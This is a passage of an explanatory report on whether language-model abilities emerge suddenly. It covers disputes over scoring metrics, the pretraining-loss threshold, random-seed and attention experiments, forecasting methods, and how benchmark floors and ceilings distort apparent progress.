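In the third test, the researchers created apparent emergence in vision models, where they knew of no earlier reports of it. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the images reconstructed to within a fixed error, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. Requiring a network to classify several handwritten characters in a row without a mistake had the same effect. These experiments show that a scoring rule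 can produce a jump, but not that scoring rules produced the jumps seen in language models.

Schaeffer and colleagues received an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". In the paper, he and his colleagues are more cautious. They conclude that some of the reported abilities appear to be mirages, and explicitly don't deny that language models can have emergent abilities. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the work had not fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

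### Disputes over the new scores

Partial credit doesn't guarantee a smooth score. The partial-credit scores that Wei and colleagues used included BLEU, which compares runs of one to four words with a reference answer and multiplies the results together. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that a perfect three-word answer can score zero because it contains no run of four words. A jump under BLEU is therefore weaker evidence of emergence than it seems.

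Token edit distance ignores how far a wrong answer is from the correct number. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487, which is 9724. If each digit is one token, an answer of 2724 is only one token away from correct, although it is off by 7,000. An answer of 9725, which is off by 1, would get the same score. They conclude that the score reflects resemblance between strings of text more than skill at arithmetic. This objection is fair if the purpose is to measure how useful the answers are. It matters less for finding out whether the models were learning anything before they could produce whole answers, since a model that gets three digits right has probably learned part of the procedure.

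Berti and colleagues also object to how Schaeffer and colleagues plotted the results from the tests with extra problems. The graph has a logarithmic vertical axis, on which a rise from 10% to 100% takes up the same space as a rise from 0.1% to 1%, so the improvement looks smooth. But accuracy on several of the arithmetic tasks still went from below 10% to nearly 100% between the smaller models and the largest, which most people would call a jump. The logarithmic axis shows that small models had some ability, but it doesn't make the later rise small. Berti and colleagues add that Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that the curves match the formula "qualitatively", without a statistical test.

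The BIG-Bench survey relied on an emergence score, which is calculated for a series of models in order of size:

emergence score = (highest result − lowest result) ÷ √(median of the squared changes between neighbouring models)

The score is negative if the best result comes from a smaller model than the worst. Berti and colleagues say that Schaeffer and colleagues required a score above 100, and suggest that anything from 20 to 100 might reasonably count too. They imagine four models that get 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% on a test. The changes are 5, 10 and 70 points, and their squares are 25, 100 and 4,900. The median square is 100, and its square root is 10. Dividing the total rise of 85 points by 10 gives a score of 8.5. Despite the 70-point leap at the end, this is far below 100 and also below the 20 that Berti and colleagues would accept, so their example counts against their own proposal too.

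Four models whose results rose in equal steps would have an emergence score of 3. Results of 5%, 5.5%, 6% and 90% would score 170, although the last step is only 14 points larger than in the original example. The score therefore depends heavily on how flat the curve was before the jump. That fits Wei's definition, in which performance stays near chance and then rises sharply, but the score can miss large jumps by models that were already improving.

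With a lower cut-off, emergence might have appeared under more of BIG-Bench's metrics. However, the hand-compiled list didn't depend on the score, and its cases came from only four metrics, so the objection weakens the second test but doesn't overturn it.

### A threshold in pretraining loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by pretraining loss instead of size. They trained more than 30 models on the same body of text, including long runs of three models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. They tested copies of these three models, saved throughout training, on 12 benchmarks. Models with the same loss performed about equally well regardless of size.

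On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the beginning as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss had fallen to about 2.2, then began to climb. A loss of 2.2 means the model typically gives the right next token a probability of about 11%. The four benchmarks were MMLU, a similar exam in Chinese called C-Eval, a set of school maths problems called GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K.

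Du and colleagues tested Schaeffer's explanation by re-scoring MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The probability that models gave to the correct option stayed flat until about the same threshold. The Brier score, for which lower is better, improved earlier, but Du and colleagues argue that this improvement was unrelated to answering the questions.

Du and colleagues' argument uses two imaginary models that ignore the question. On a test with four options, where each is correct equally often, the first model always puts all its probability on option A. Its Brier score is 0 when A is right and 2 otherwise, for an average of 1.5. The second model gives every option 25% and always scores 0.75. This lower score is much better, although neither model uses any knowledge of the subject. Only a score below 0.75 shows that a model can distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and Du and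 colleagues' models scored below 0.75 only after passing the threshold.

The same reasoning casts doubt on the re-scored LaMDA results. Du and colleagues estimate that only the largest model beat the guessing baseline, so the smooth improvement among the smaller models may have been irrelevant to the tasks. Their estimate relies on a guess about how Schaeffer and colleagues scaled the Brier score. But Wei and colleagues found a similar pattern in their own multiple-choice tasks. As models grew, the loss fell for both right and wrong options, because larger models gave fewer extreme probabilities. The two losses diverged only at a certain model size, and scores rose substantially around the same size. So, at least on multiple-choice tests, a smoothly falling loss isn't always evidence that a model is getting better at the task.

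Du's threshold is a trend break, not a discontinuity, because scores climb gradually once they leave the guessing level. It fits Wei's definition of emergence, since anyone extending the flat part of the line would have predicted no climb. It is also compatible with Schaeffer's formula, which could make the climb look steeper on tasks with long answers.

It is less clear why the threshold exists. The reading-comprehension test RACE has nearly the same multiple-choice format as MMLU, but scores on it improved from the start, so the format alone can't explain the threshold. Du and colleagues suspect that the four benchmarks that improved late are harder. They marked the maths problems only by exact answer, so the evidence from continuous scores comes from two multiple-choice exams. The figure of 2.2 also can't be applied to other models, because loss depends on the training text and how it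 is divided into tokens.

By contrast, Berti and colleagues describe a later study, by Sun and Wang in 2025, that found no sharp transition on 12 benchmarks as models grew. It used two public leaderboards, one with 1,186 models and the other with 4,569. But combining many kinds of model can hide sudden improvements if they happen at a different size for each kind. Wei and colleagues found such differences in size. A version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA, with 137 billion, and GPT-3, with 175 billion, were still close to guessing.

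### When only a complete answer counts

For some tasks, all-or-nothing marking measures what the user wants, and partial credit is the more artificial choice. An accountant who needs a total has little use for one with three of its four digits correct. Wei and colleagues consider an exact match the only sensible score for unscrambling words. A rise in completed tasks from 36% to 82% is a real change for someone who needs those tasks done, even if nothing unusual happened during training.

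For other work, the number of mistakes matters more. An editor correcting a 20-sentence machine translation might have to fix four sentences with one model, one with the next and hardly any with a third. The editor's workload falls steadily, although the share of perfect translations jumps.

Whether progress looks gradual or sudden depends largely on how easily the user can detect a failure. If a programmer has automatic tests that reliably catch faulty code, a model that succeeds 36% of the time will produce at least one working version in three independent attempts about 74% of the time. With 20 attempts, even a 12% success rate gives about a 93% chance. The programmer can therefore use the model early and see it improve gradually. A manager with no easy way to check the work might want 90% of tasks to be right the first time. For a 20-step task, that requires 99.5% accuracy per step, so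 a model that gets 19 steps out of 20 right may go unused. When a slightly better model passes the manager's threshold, the improvement will seem sudden.

This could partly explain what Willison noticed about coding agents in late 2025, when only incrementally better models became reliable enough for daily work. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences, and in 2023 they knew of no studies on whether people's judgements of AI have such thresholds.

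### What re-scoring can settle

Re-scoring the same answers can show that a sudden rise in the published score doesn't require a sudden change in the model. Schaeffer and colleagues showed this convincingly for GPT-3's arithmetic. But their results also show that researchers can create or remove a jump by choosing the metric, so one smooth curve doesn't prove that nothing changed abruptly. To find out what happened inside the models, researchers have to study training, including how results vary between runs with different random starting points and how a network's internal mechanisms develop.

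Whole-task success can still be hard to forecast when accuracy on each step improves smoothly. If a forecaster expects an accuracy of 0.95 per step and could be wrong by 0.03 in either direction, success on the 20-step task could be anywhere from 19% to 67%. Wei and colleagues likewise found no straightforward way to predict from their loss curves when scores would rise sharply.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), warns that specific capabilities can appear unpredictably while overall performance improves steadily, and notes that researchers disagree about how unpredictable these leaps are. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also describes the suddenness of such leaps as contested.

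Bengio and colleagues' main example, however, is models that became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. That jump came from a new way of using the models, so re-scoring the answers wouldn't make it disappear. Wei and colleagues had also reported that training models with as few as 40 million parameters to write out their intermediate steps improved their eight-digit addition.

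The two explanations of emergence have different consequences for governments and companies that want advance warning of a dangerous capability. If all-or-nothing marking causes the jump, evaluators can anticipate the capability by tracking accuracy on the individual steps. If models perform at chance until their loss falls below a threshold, even a continuous score on the task may give no warning, and evaluators would have to know the threshold before any model had reached it.

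## What controlled training runs show about sudden learning

Researchers can look for sudden learning by training models, saving copies along the way, and repeating the training while changing only the random starting point. In small models, they have found skills that appear within a short stretch of training while the average error falls smoothly. They have also found that whether a model acquires a skill at all depends partly on chance.

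### How sudden skills can produce a smooth loss curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that the smooth fall in loss is the sum of many small jumps. They suppose that predicting text takes a long list of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A model either has a given skill or lacks it. It learns the most frequently needed skills first, and the need for them falls off steeply down the list:

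share of predictions that need skill number k: pₖ = k^−(α+1) ÷ Z

average loss above its minimum after n skills: roughly proportional to n^−α

Here α is a positive constant, and Z makes the shares add up to one. Suppose α is 1 and a missing skill adds 1 to the loss on every prediction that needs it. Then 61% of predictions need skill 1, 15% need skill 2, and 0.07% need skill 30.

| Skills learned | Average loss above minimum | Extra loss where skill 30 is needed |
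|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.058 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.030 | 1 |
| 40 | 0.015 | 0 |
| 80 | 0.008 | 0 |

Each doubling of the number of skills learned roughly halves the average loss, so its graph looks smooth. Skill 30 goes from absent to present in a single step, but this lowers the average loss only from 0.0206 to 0.0199. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, a network twice as large learns twice as many skills. The loss then falls as a power law in model size, which is what developers observe.

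Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether the number of ones in three particular positions of a 100-digit binary string was odd or even, and some subtasks came up far more often than others. As the researchers enlarged the network or the training set, the loss on a typical subtask stayed flat and then dropped, while the average loss over all 500 fell smoothly. This shows that the mechanism can work, but the researchers built the data to have the structure their theory requires.

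Results on real text were more mixed. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on about 10 million tokens for several sizes of Pythia, a family of openly available language models. For some tokens the loss dropped at one particular model size, but for most it fell at several sizes. They suggest that most tokens depend on several skills. This makes the theory hard to refute, since it can explain a sharp drop by one skill and a gradual decline by many. They acknowledge that treating learning as smooth might be simpler, and say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything models learn is discrete. They had only one training run per size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise.

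Later researchers have found faults in the theory but kept using it. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the theory accurately predicts how loss falls with model size but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training time. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the theory to derive a formula for training on a limited supply of text, where repeating the same text adds no new rare skills.

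### Training the same model hundreds of times

Researchers can separate a real jump from noise by training the same model repeatedly with different random seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the network's initial settings and the order of the training data. Graphs of performance against model size usually show one run at each size. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small models from hundreds of seeds at each size.

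Researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained 200 models of each size, with the same design and training settings but different random seeds. At many sizes the results formed two clusters, one of models that could add the longer numbers and one of models that couldn't.

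As the networks grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success. The average over all seeds, the share of runs that scored above 20%, and the average score of those runs all rose more gradually.

To see how this affects a published graph, suppose that a training run scores either 0 or 100, and that its chance of scoring 100 at four successive model sizes is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90%. The average score rises steadily with size, but a developer who trains one model at each size has a 71% chance of seeing a single jump from 0 to 100. The jump comes at the second size in 15% of all cases, at the third in 34% and at the fourth in 23%. In most of the remaining cases, the scores go up and down.

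Zhao and colleagues found real cases of both patterns. In a counting task with 250 seeds per network size, they could pick one seed whose results rose almost in a straight line and another whose results leapt. The same seed produces unrelated starting points in networks of different sizes, so each graph is a series of independent draws. As the researchers widened the networks, average accuracy first fell and then rose. It fell because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept getting better, so the average alone could wrongly suggest that larger models temporarily lose the skill.

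Training large language models hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues started with Alibaba's pretrained Qwen2.5 models. They replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random numbers, then trained the models further on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They did this 80 times for each mixture with the 500-million-parameter model. When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, most runs scored near zero. At 10%, one cluster of runs stayed near zero and another scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. Above 20%, every run scored around that level or higher.

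These clusters differ mostly in answer format. A model near zero fails to give a valid answer, while one at 25% answers in the right form but may only be guessing. The experiment also measures how a damaged model relearns a skill, which may differ from how a new model learns it. Size still had the expected effect, with the 1.5-billion-parameter version consistently scoring around the guessing level or higher on the 10% mixture.

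A larger model can do worse than a smaller one if it learns the wrong rule. Zhao and colleagues trained models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit both the correct English rule and a simpler, wrong one. Models with three layers scored around 70% on sentences that distinguish the rules. Most models with six layers scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they consistently applied the wrong rule.

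### Neither a mirage nor a fixed threshold

Zhao and colleagues still found two clusters when they used continuous scores, so they reject the view that jumps are only an effect of all-or-nothing scoring. For addition, they took the highest loss on any token in each correct answer and averaged it over the test. This score has no pass mark, but its distribution had two peaks. The distribution of loss on MMLU also had two peaks, and it showed clusters among weak models that did not appear in the accuracy figures. The loss on the training text had only one peak, so ordinary variation in training doesn't explain the clusters.

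They also show that a skill can become available at a smaller size than the one where a graph jumps. On addition, no model did well with fewer than three layers or, in the experiments on width, fewer than two attention heads per layer. (Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that select which earlier tokens to use.) At those sizes a cluster of runs succeeded, but most still failed. Someone who trained only one model per size would probably see the jump at a larger size and overestimate how large a network the skill needs.

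This explains most of the abruptness, but not all. The chance of success still jumped from zero to above zero between two and three layers. Since a network can't have two and a half layers, the experiment can't show whether smaller increases in size would have smoothed out that jump too.

### What changes inside a model

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside language models for the cause of sudden learning. They studied Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each size. Each model trained for 143,000 steps, or updates to the network, and a copy was saved every 1,000 steps for most of that time.

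The four tasks were copying a string, repeating a word that had appeared earlier in the text, continuing a numbered list, and choosing which of two names in a sentence should come next. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned to copy the string, while some smaller ones never did. Models of the same size learned it at very different times, but larger models learned it earlier on average. Baherwani and colleagues think this explains why success is more common among large models.

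The jumps appeared in the probability that a model gave to the correct token, which is a continuous measure. This probability stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next, a gap of less than 1% of the full run. But each graph followed a single example. Different examples of the same task jumped at different times, so an average over a whole benchmark would rise more gradually.

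The researchers then tested whether attention caused the jumps. Each attention head gives a weight to every earlier token, and these weights make up its attention pattern. In the copying task, a head that had spread its weights almost evenly began to concentrate on the previous token, and another began to pick out the token to copy. To see whether such changes were enough to produce the skill, the researchers did the following:

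1. They took the first saved copy that could do the task and the copy just before it, which couldn't.
2. They gave both the same text and recorded the later copy's attention patterns.
3. They inserted these patterns into the earlier copy, one head at a time, and measured how much the probability of the correct token rose.
4. They selected the 16 heads with the largest effect and inserted all their patterns together.

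With these patterns in place, the earlier copy recovered most of the later one's performance. Inserting patterns from more heads had a larger effect, so the skill didn't depend on any single head. This is stronger evidence than a coincidence in timing because the researchers changed the attention and the skill appeared. It also suggests that the rest of the network was nearly ready and lacked only the right information from earlier in the text. However, the skill appeared at most about 1,000 steps early, and the researchers had chosen the heads for their effect on that same example.

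Baherwani and colleagues used artificial tasks to vary how hard a pattern was to find. In one task, each digit of a binary string depended on a few digits of an earlier string. The loss fell in stages, with each drop coming when the network learned which earlier digits determined one of the new ones. In another task, the rule always used three neighbouring cells, but the researchers varied the length of the string. With short strings the loss fell smoothly, with longer ones it stayed flat and then dropped, and with 512 cells the models learned nothing in 10,000 training steps. When the researchers nudged the models' attention towards the right cells, the flat period shrank to about 100 steps at any length.

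The same rule can therefore produce smooth or sudden learning depending on how much irrelevant material surrounds it. The type of network matters too. MLP-Mixer, which replaces attention with a fixed learned way of mixing positions, learned the binary-string task about ten times faster than a transformer but did worse on the task with neighbouring cells.

### A sudden change in a Shakespeare model

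Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for an abrupt change in a much smaller model, with 3.6 million parameters. They called such a change a "phase transition", the physics term for changes such as water turning to steam. The model learned from a collection of Shakespeare's text to write one character at a time. They trained it from five random seeds and examined the words it produced.

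Around steps 230 to 250 of a 600-step run, several measures changed together. The average length of correct words began to climb from about 1.5 characters to 2.5. The variety of misspelt words peaked and then collapsed. The model had been writing "y" and briefly wrote "yo" before "you" became common. The distribution of correct words across the text also changed, but the loss curve showed nothing unusual.

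Hong and Hong's results are weaker evidence of sudden learning than the attention experiments. They count a word as correct only if the whole word appears in the Shakespeare text, so steady improvement on individual letters could produce a fairly sharp rise in correct words, even though they present their measures as continuous and therefore free of scoring artefacts. The timing of the transition is also imprecise, since they describe the model at step 300 as still approaching it. They tested one design on one small text, and acknowledge that they haven't linked the changes in the output to changes inside the network.

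### Forecasting when a skill will appear

If the chance of success changes smoothly, a forecaster could try to predict both that chance and the score of a successful run, as Zhao and colleagues recommend. This requires many runs, including some that already succeed. Forecasting is harder when every existing model does no better than guessing.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to get information from such models. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on examples of a particular task. They found that a fine-tuned model starts to beat guessing at a higher pretraining loss, that is, at an earlier stage of development, than a model that sees only a few examples in its prompt. More fine-tuning examples move the starting point earlier still. They described the pattern with two equations:

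score = A × max(E − loss, 0) + B

E = k × (log D)^α + C

B is the score from guessing and E is the loss at which improvement begins. D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and the fit determines the other constants. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned weak models on different amounts of data, fitted the curve, and extended it down to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt. They used the extended curve to forecast when untuned models will begin to improve.

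They tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models, using the 3-billion-parameter version to forecast the known results of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. On all four benchmarks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the actual loss. When they withheld the stronger copies of the small model, the forecasts still worked up to 4.3 times ahead in training compute for MMLU and 3.9 times ahead for the maths problems in GSM8K, but only about two times ahead for the other two benchmarks. By comparison, OpenAI had predicted results 1,000 times ahead, but for skills that smaller models already showed to some degree.

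Snell and colleagues also applied their method to APPS, a hard programming benchmark on which Meta's LLaMA 2 models solved less than 0.2% of the problems. They predicted that the same kind of model would begin to improve at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. The largest LLaMA 2 model had 70 billion, so they couldn't check the prediction.

Researchers can also replace pass-or-fail scores with a measure that changes earlier. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, gave models a worked solution written by an expert or a stronger model, and recorded how well they predicted each token. A model that can't solve a problem may still predict the right next step when given the steps before it. The researchers used results from the first 80,000 training steps of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters,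 to forecast its scores on ten benchmarks at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far into training.

The average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from general loss and 5.5 from compute. But the new measure was the most accurate on only five of the ten benchmarks, and all ten were multiple-choice tests that require little reasoning. Patel and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Lourie and colleagues, which found that only a minority of such forecasts hold up at larger scales. The Pythia results suggest this approach might fail for some skills, because even the probability of the correct token stayed very low in those runs until just before the skill appeared.

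Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, looked for a mechanism that forms before models learn induction, which means continuing a sequence by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what came next. Transformers first develop an attention head that attends to the previous token, so Howe used the formation of that head as an alarm. In 30 two-layer models that differed only in their random seeds, induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm typically came 975 steps earlier, a lead of about 15% of the training steps before induction. An alarm based on loss was equally good at ranking the runs by when induction appeared, but it gave only about 50 steps of warning.

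Howe then fixed the rule in advance and tried it on new models. Forecast ranges 300 steps wide contained the true time in 10 of 10 runs with a changed network and 9 of 10 with a changed artificial language. These ranges are useful, but even always guessing step 6,500 would have been wrong by at most 900 steps in the original runs.

The fixed delay failed when Howe changed how training worked. Halving the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, more than doubled the delay. Induction usually arrived at about 1.19 times the step of the alarm, and this ratio was more stable than the delay. An alarm at step 50,000 would give a forecast of about step 59,500, with a range from 55,500 to 68,000. Howe set this new rule before a further test, where its range covered all five runs.

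False alarms are the other risk. Howe trained models that could never learn induction, either because their data contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. In an artificial language where looking at the previous token was useful for reasons other than induction, the simple alarm went off in all ten of these models. Howe removed the false alarms by also requiring early signs of copying in the model's predictions.

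### From small models to frontier systems

Howe's method requires a known precursor, which researchers lack for most of the capabilities that worry them. It also requires many calibration runs, including some in which the skill can't form. Howe points out that frontier developers have only one run of each model. Without repeated runs, nobody can tell whether a new ability in a frontier model was likely from the start or a matter of luck.

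Another problem is that the models in the random-seed and attention experiments were small. The largest had 1.5 billion parameters, less than a hundredth as many as GPT-3 had in 2020. Researchers can predict some things about large models from small ones. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) describes a case in which developers accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. But it treats emergent behaviour as an important challenge for this approach, because a small model may show no trace of the behaviour researchers want to study.

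Copying a string is also much simpler than most work people give to frontier models. Repairing a large program, for example, probably takes many skills. According to Michaud and colleagues' theory, performance on a task improves gradually if models learn the relevant skills at widely separated times, and suddenly if they learn them close together. The toy experiments don't show which is true of programming, and they don't cover the long additional training that produces reasoning models. Patel and colleagues followed a reasoning version of OLMo-3-7B through that stage, but extrapolated their measure only to about twice the training compute.

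Finally, a jump during training may not appear as a jump between releases. The ten largest Pythia models all learned to copy strings abruptly, but anyone who saw only the finished models would find that they could all do it. A release would show this kind of jump only if the previous model had finished training without the skill. Even then, the jump would show up in a broad index only if the skill affected many of its tests or if several skills appeared together.

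## What happens when benchmarks run out of room

Benchmark scores cannot go below 0% or above 100%, so steady progress in models' abilities can look like stagnation near either end of the scale and like a leap in the middle.

### Floors and ceilings

Suppose seven models come out one after another, each two units more capable than the last. They all take an older test and a harder one. Scores on both tests follow the logistic curve that Epoch AI uses in its index, but the harder test's curve begins to rise six units later.

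| Model | Older test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| B | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| C | 12% | 0.0% |
| D | 50% | 0.2% |
| E | 88% | 1.8% |
| F | 98% | 12% |
| G | 99.8% | 50% |

On the older test, model B looks hardly better than model A. Models D and E then each gain 38 points, and after that progress almost stops. The flat stretch at the bottom is a floor effect, and the one at the top is a ceiling effect. An observer with only the older test would say that AI stalled after model E, while one with only the harder test would say that it took off with model F.

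Scores can climb the steep part of the curve quickly. On ARC-AGI's visual puzzles, a rise from 12% to 88% corresponds to a gain of about 19 points on Epoch's index, which takes about 16 months at the recent pace.

These effects make it impossible to compare GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5 properly on one ordinary test. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). That left GPT-5 at most 13.6 points to gain, less than a third of GPT-4's gain over GPT-3. Before GPT-5 came out, OpenAI's o3 had reached 93% on MMLU, and its o4-mini had reached 99% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems.

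Epoch AI used different benchmarks for each of the two upgrades it compared. It chose widely cited tests of the time, especially ones that the earlier model struggled with, and found dramatic gains both times. This is a reasonable way to meet Epoch's aim of capturing how much progress people perceived. But it can't show which upgrade was larger, because tests that the older model did poorly on leave the newer one the most room to improve.

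### Progress near the top

A rise from 90% to 95% adds as many correct answers as a rise from 50% to 55%, but it halves the number of mistakes, while the lower rise removes only a tenth of them. On the logistic curve, the higher rise is about 3.7 times as large a gain in ability. Epoch AI also considers it arguably harder and more significant, although it counts only percentage points when comparing GPT versions.

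This reasoning assumes that the remaining questions are difficult, but the answer key may just be wrong for some of them. Lee reports that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, which makes it impossible to score much above 93% without cheating. Frontier models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, a range so narrow that the differences could be noise.

A false ceiling also hides progress below it. Suppose a model is marked wrong on every faulty MMLU question, while its accuracy on the sound ones rises from 90% to 99%. Its error rate on the sound questions falls to a tenth, but its published score rises only from 84% to 93%, so its apparent error rate roughly halves. Someone who used the logistic curve to estimate ability, assuming a ceiling of 100%, would find little more than a third of the true gain.

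Often nobody knows the highest score that models can reach on a benchmark. SWE-bench Verified tests models on fixing problems in real open-source software. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on it, up from 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 two months earlier. In the forum discussion *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, one commenter's method of converting these scores into time horizons implied a rise of about 5.7 times. The commenter had never published the method because scores seemed to level off at some unknown point well below 100%, and had doubted that 93.9% was possible.

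The size of the jump depends heavily on the benchmark's true ceiling, which is uncertain. With a ceiling of 100%, the ratio of Mythos's score to the room left above it was 3.7 times that of Opus 4.6. If the true ceiling were 95%, Mythos's ratio would be 15 times that of Opus 4.6. The raw scores show a large fall in failures, but not how large a gain in ability produced it, though another participant in the discussion thought they were enough to show a huge discontinuous jump.

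### New tests begin near zero

When a benchmark saturates, researchers replace it with a harder one. They choose tasks that current models fail, so scores on each new test start near the minimum, with the steep part of the curve still ahead. This selection alone can make scores rise later. Suppose the designers keep only the questions that a model got wrong on a single try, and that the model had a one-in-five chance of answering each correctly. Its score at launch is zero, but if it retakes the test, it will score about 20% without having improved.

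Dan Hendrycks, the lead author of MMLU, also co-authored one of its successors, Humanity's Last Exam. The best model scored 13.4% when the exam came out in early 2025, and Lee reports 44.7% for Google's Gemini 3.1 in April 2026. FrontierMath, Epoch's collection of very hard mathematics problems, has less room for improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part, in September 2026.

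Scores on the successors to ARC-AGI rose even faster. In the 2025 competition run by ARC Prize, the foundation behind these benchmarks, the best entry scored 24% on the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the next year's winner scored 91.25%.

Steady progress could produce this apparent leap. If ARC-AGI-2 has the same slope as the original ARC-AGI, a year's progress at the pace of Epoch's index would take a score from 24% to about 86%. The comparison is rough because the slope may differ. The competition's entries also have to run offline, whereas Epoch's line follows the best models available.

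ARC-AGI-3 is harder to explain this way. It puts a model into unfamiliar games without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the goal. When the test launched in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the frontier models ARC Prize tested, at 0.5% (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*). Less than six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. Epoch's index gains about 7 points in half a year, which would raise a score from 0.5% to only about 2% on a test with the original ARC-AGI's slope.

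So either the curve for ARC-AGI-3 is far steeper, or models improved at this kind of task much faster than they did in general. The second explanation has some support, since ARC Prize found that Astra wrote itself compact symbolic descriptions of how each game worked. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist who usually criticizes claims about language models, called the system impressive and said the key question was how robust this ability is. Developers may also have trained their models on similar games once the benchmark became well known, which would raise the score faster than the general ability it is supposed to measure.

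Astra's result also depended on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). It scored 99.9% with an adapter made for OpenAI's models, which preserved its hidden reasoning between calls. OpenAI announced the higher figure and described the benchmark as saturated. But *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) overstates the harness's role in its title, since Astra had passed 60% without the adapter.

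On the logistic curve, the adapter's effect is even larger than the step from Opus 4.6 to Astra, but this mostly reflects how unreliable the conversion becomes near 100%. If Astra had scored 99% with the adapter instead of 99.9%, the adapter's apparent effect would shrink by more than a third.

Replacing tests is also getting expensive. One speaker in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed* describes a common worry that benchmarks like FrontierMath approach saturation within a year or two, while new ones cost millions of dollars to build. If researchers can't keep up, more of the record of AI progress will consist of short, steep climbs on different tests.

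### The upper limit of METR's tasks

METR's time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, covers a much wider range than an ordinary exam. In January 2026, METR increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, out of 228 in total. METR warned that the set still had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do, and no task in the set takes a person more than 30 hours.

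When a model nears the top of METR's range, its estimate has a very wide interval, whereas a model near the top of an ordinary exam just gets a score close to 100%. METR has to find the task length at which the model begins to fail, and a model that rarely fails provides little evidence of where that is. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved an estimate of about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

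Most of the 228 tasks are too easy to help measure Opus 4.6. The forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat* reports that the model succeeded 98% of the time on the 82 tasks of up to four minutes, and 94% of the time on those between 16 minutes and 1.1 hours. If the slope of the success curve is known, the information from a task is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of success. The 82 short tasks therefore provide about as much information as six tasks on which the model has a 50% chance of success.

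The problem got worse with Claude Mythos Preview. In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version had a 50% horizon of "at least" 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer. METR added its warning about horizons above 16 hours when it put the model on its public graph.

METR may still be able to tell which of Mythos and Opus 4.6 is better, even though the interval for Mythos includes the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6. A METR researcher replied to *You're gonna need a bigger boat* that most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, so differences between models are generally significant despite the wide intervals. Similarly, two students who sit the same exam can be ranked with some confidence even if nobody knows how hard the exam was. But the size of the gap is uncertain, and anyone trying to tell a leap from an ordinary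 improvement needs to know it.

Saturation can also make progress on METR's graph look faster than it is. METR's estimates of how long tasks take are noisy, so the tasks it rates as longest are likely to be ones whose times it overestimated. METR estimates that correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. On an ordinary exam, by contrast, progress seems to stop as scores approach the maximum, so two observers using different saturated tests could reach opposite conclusions about the same models.

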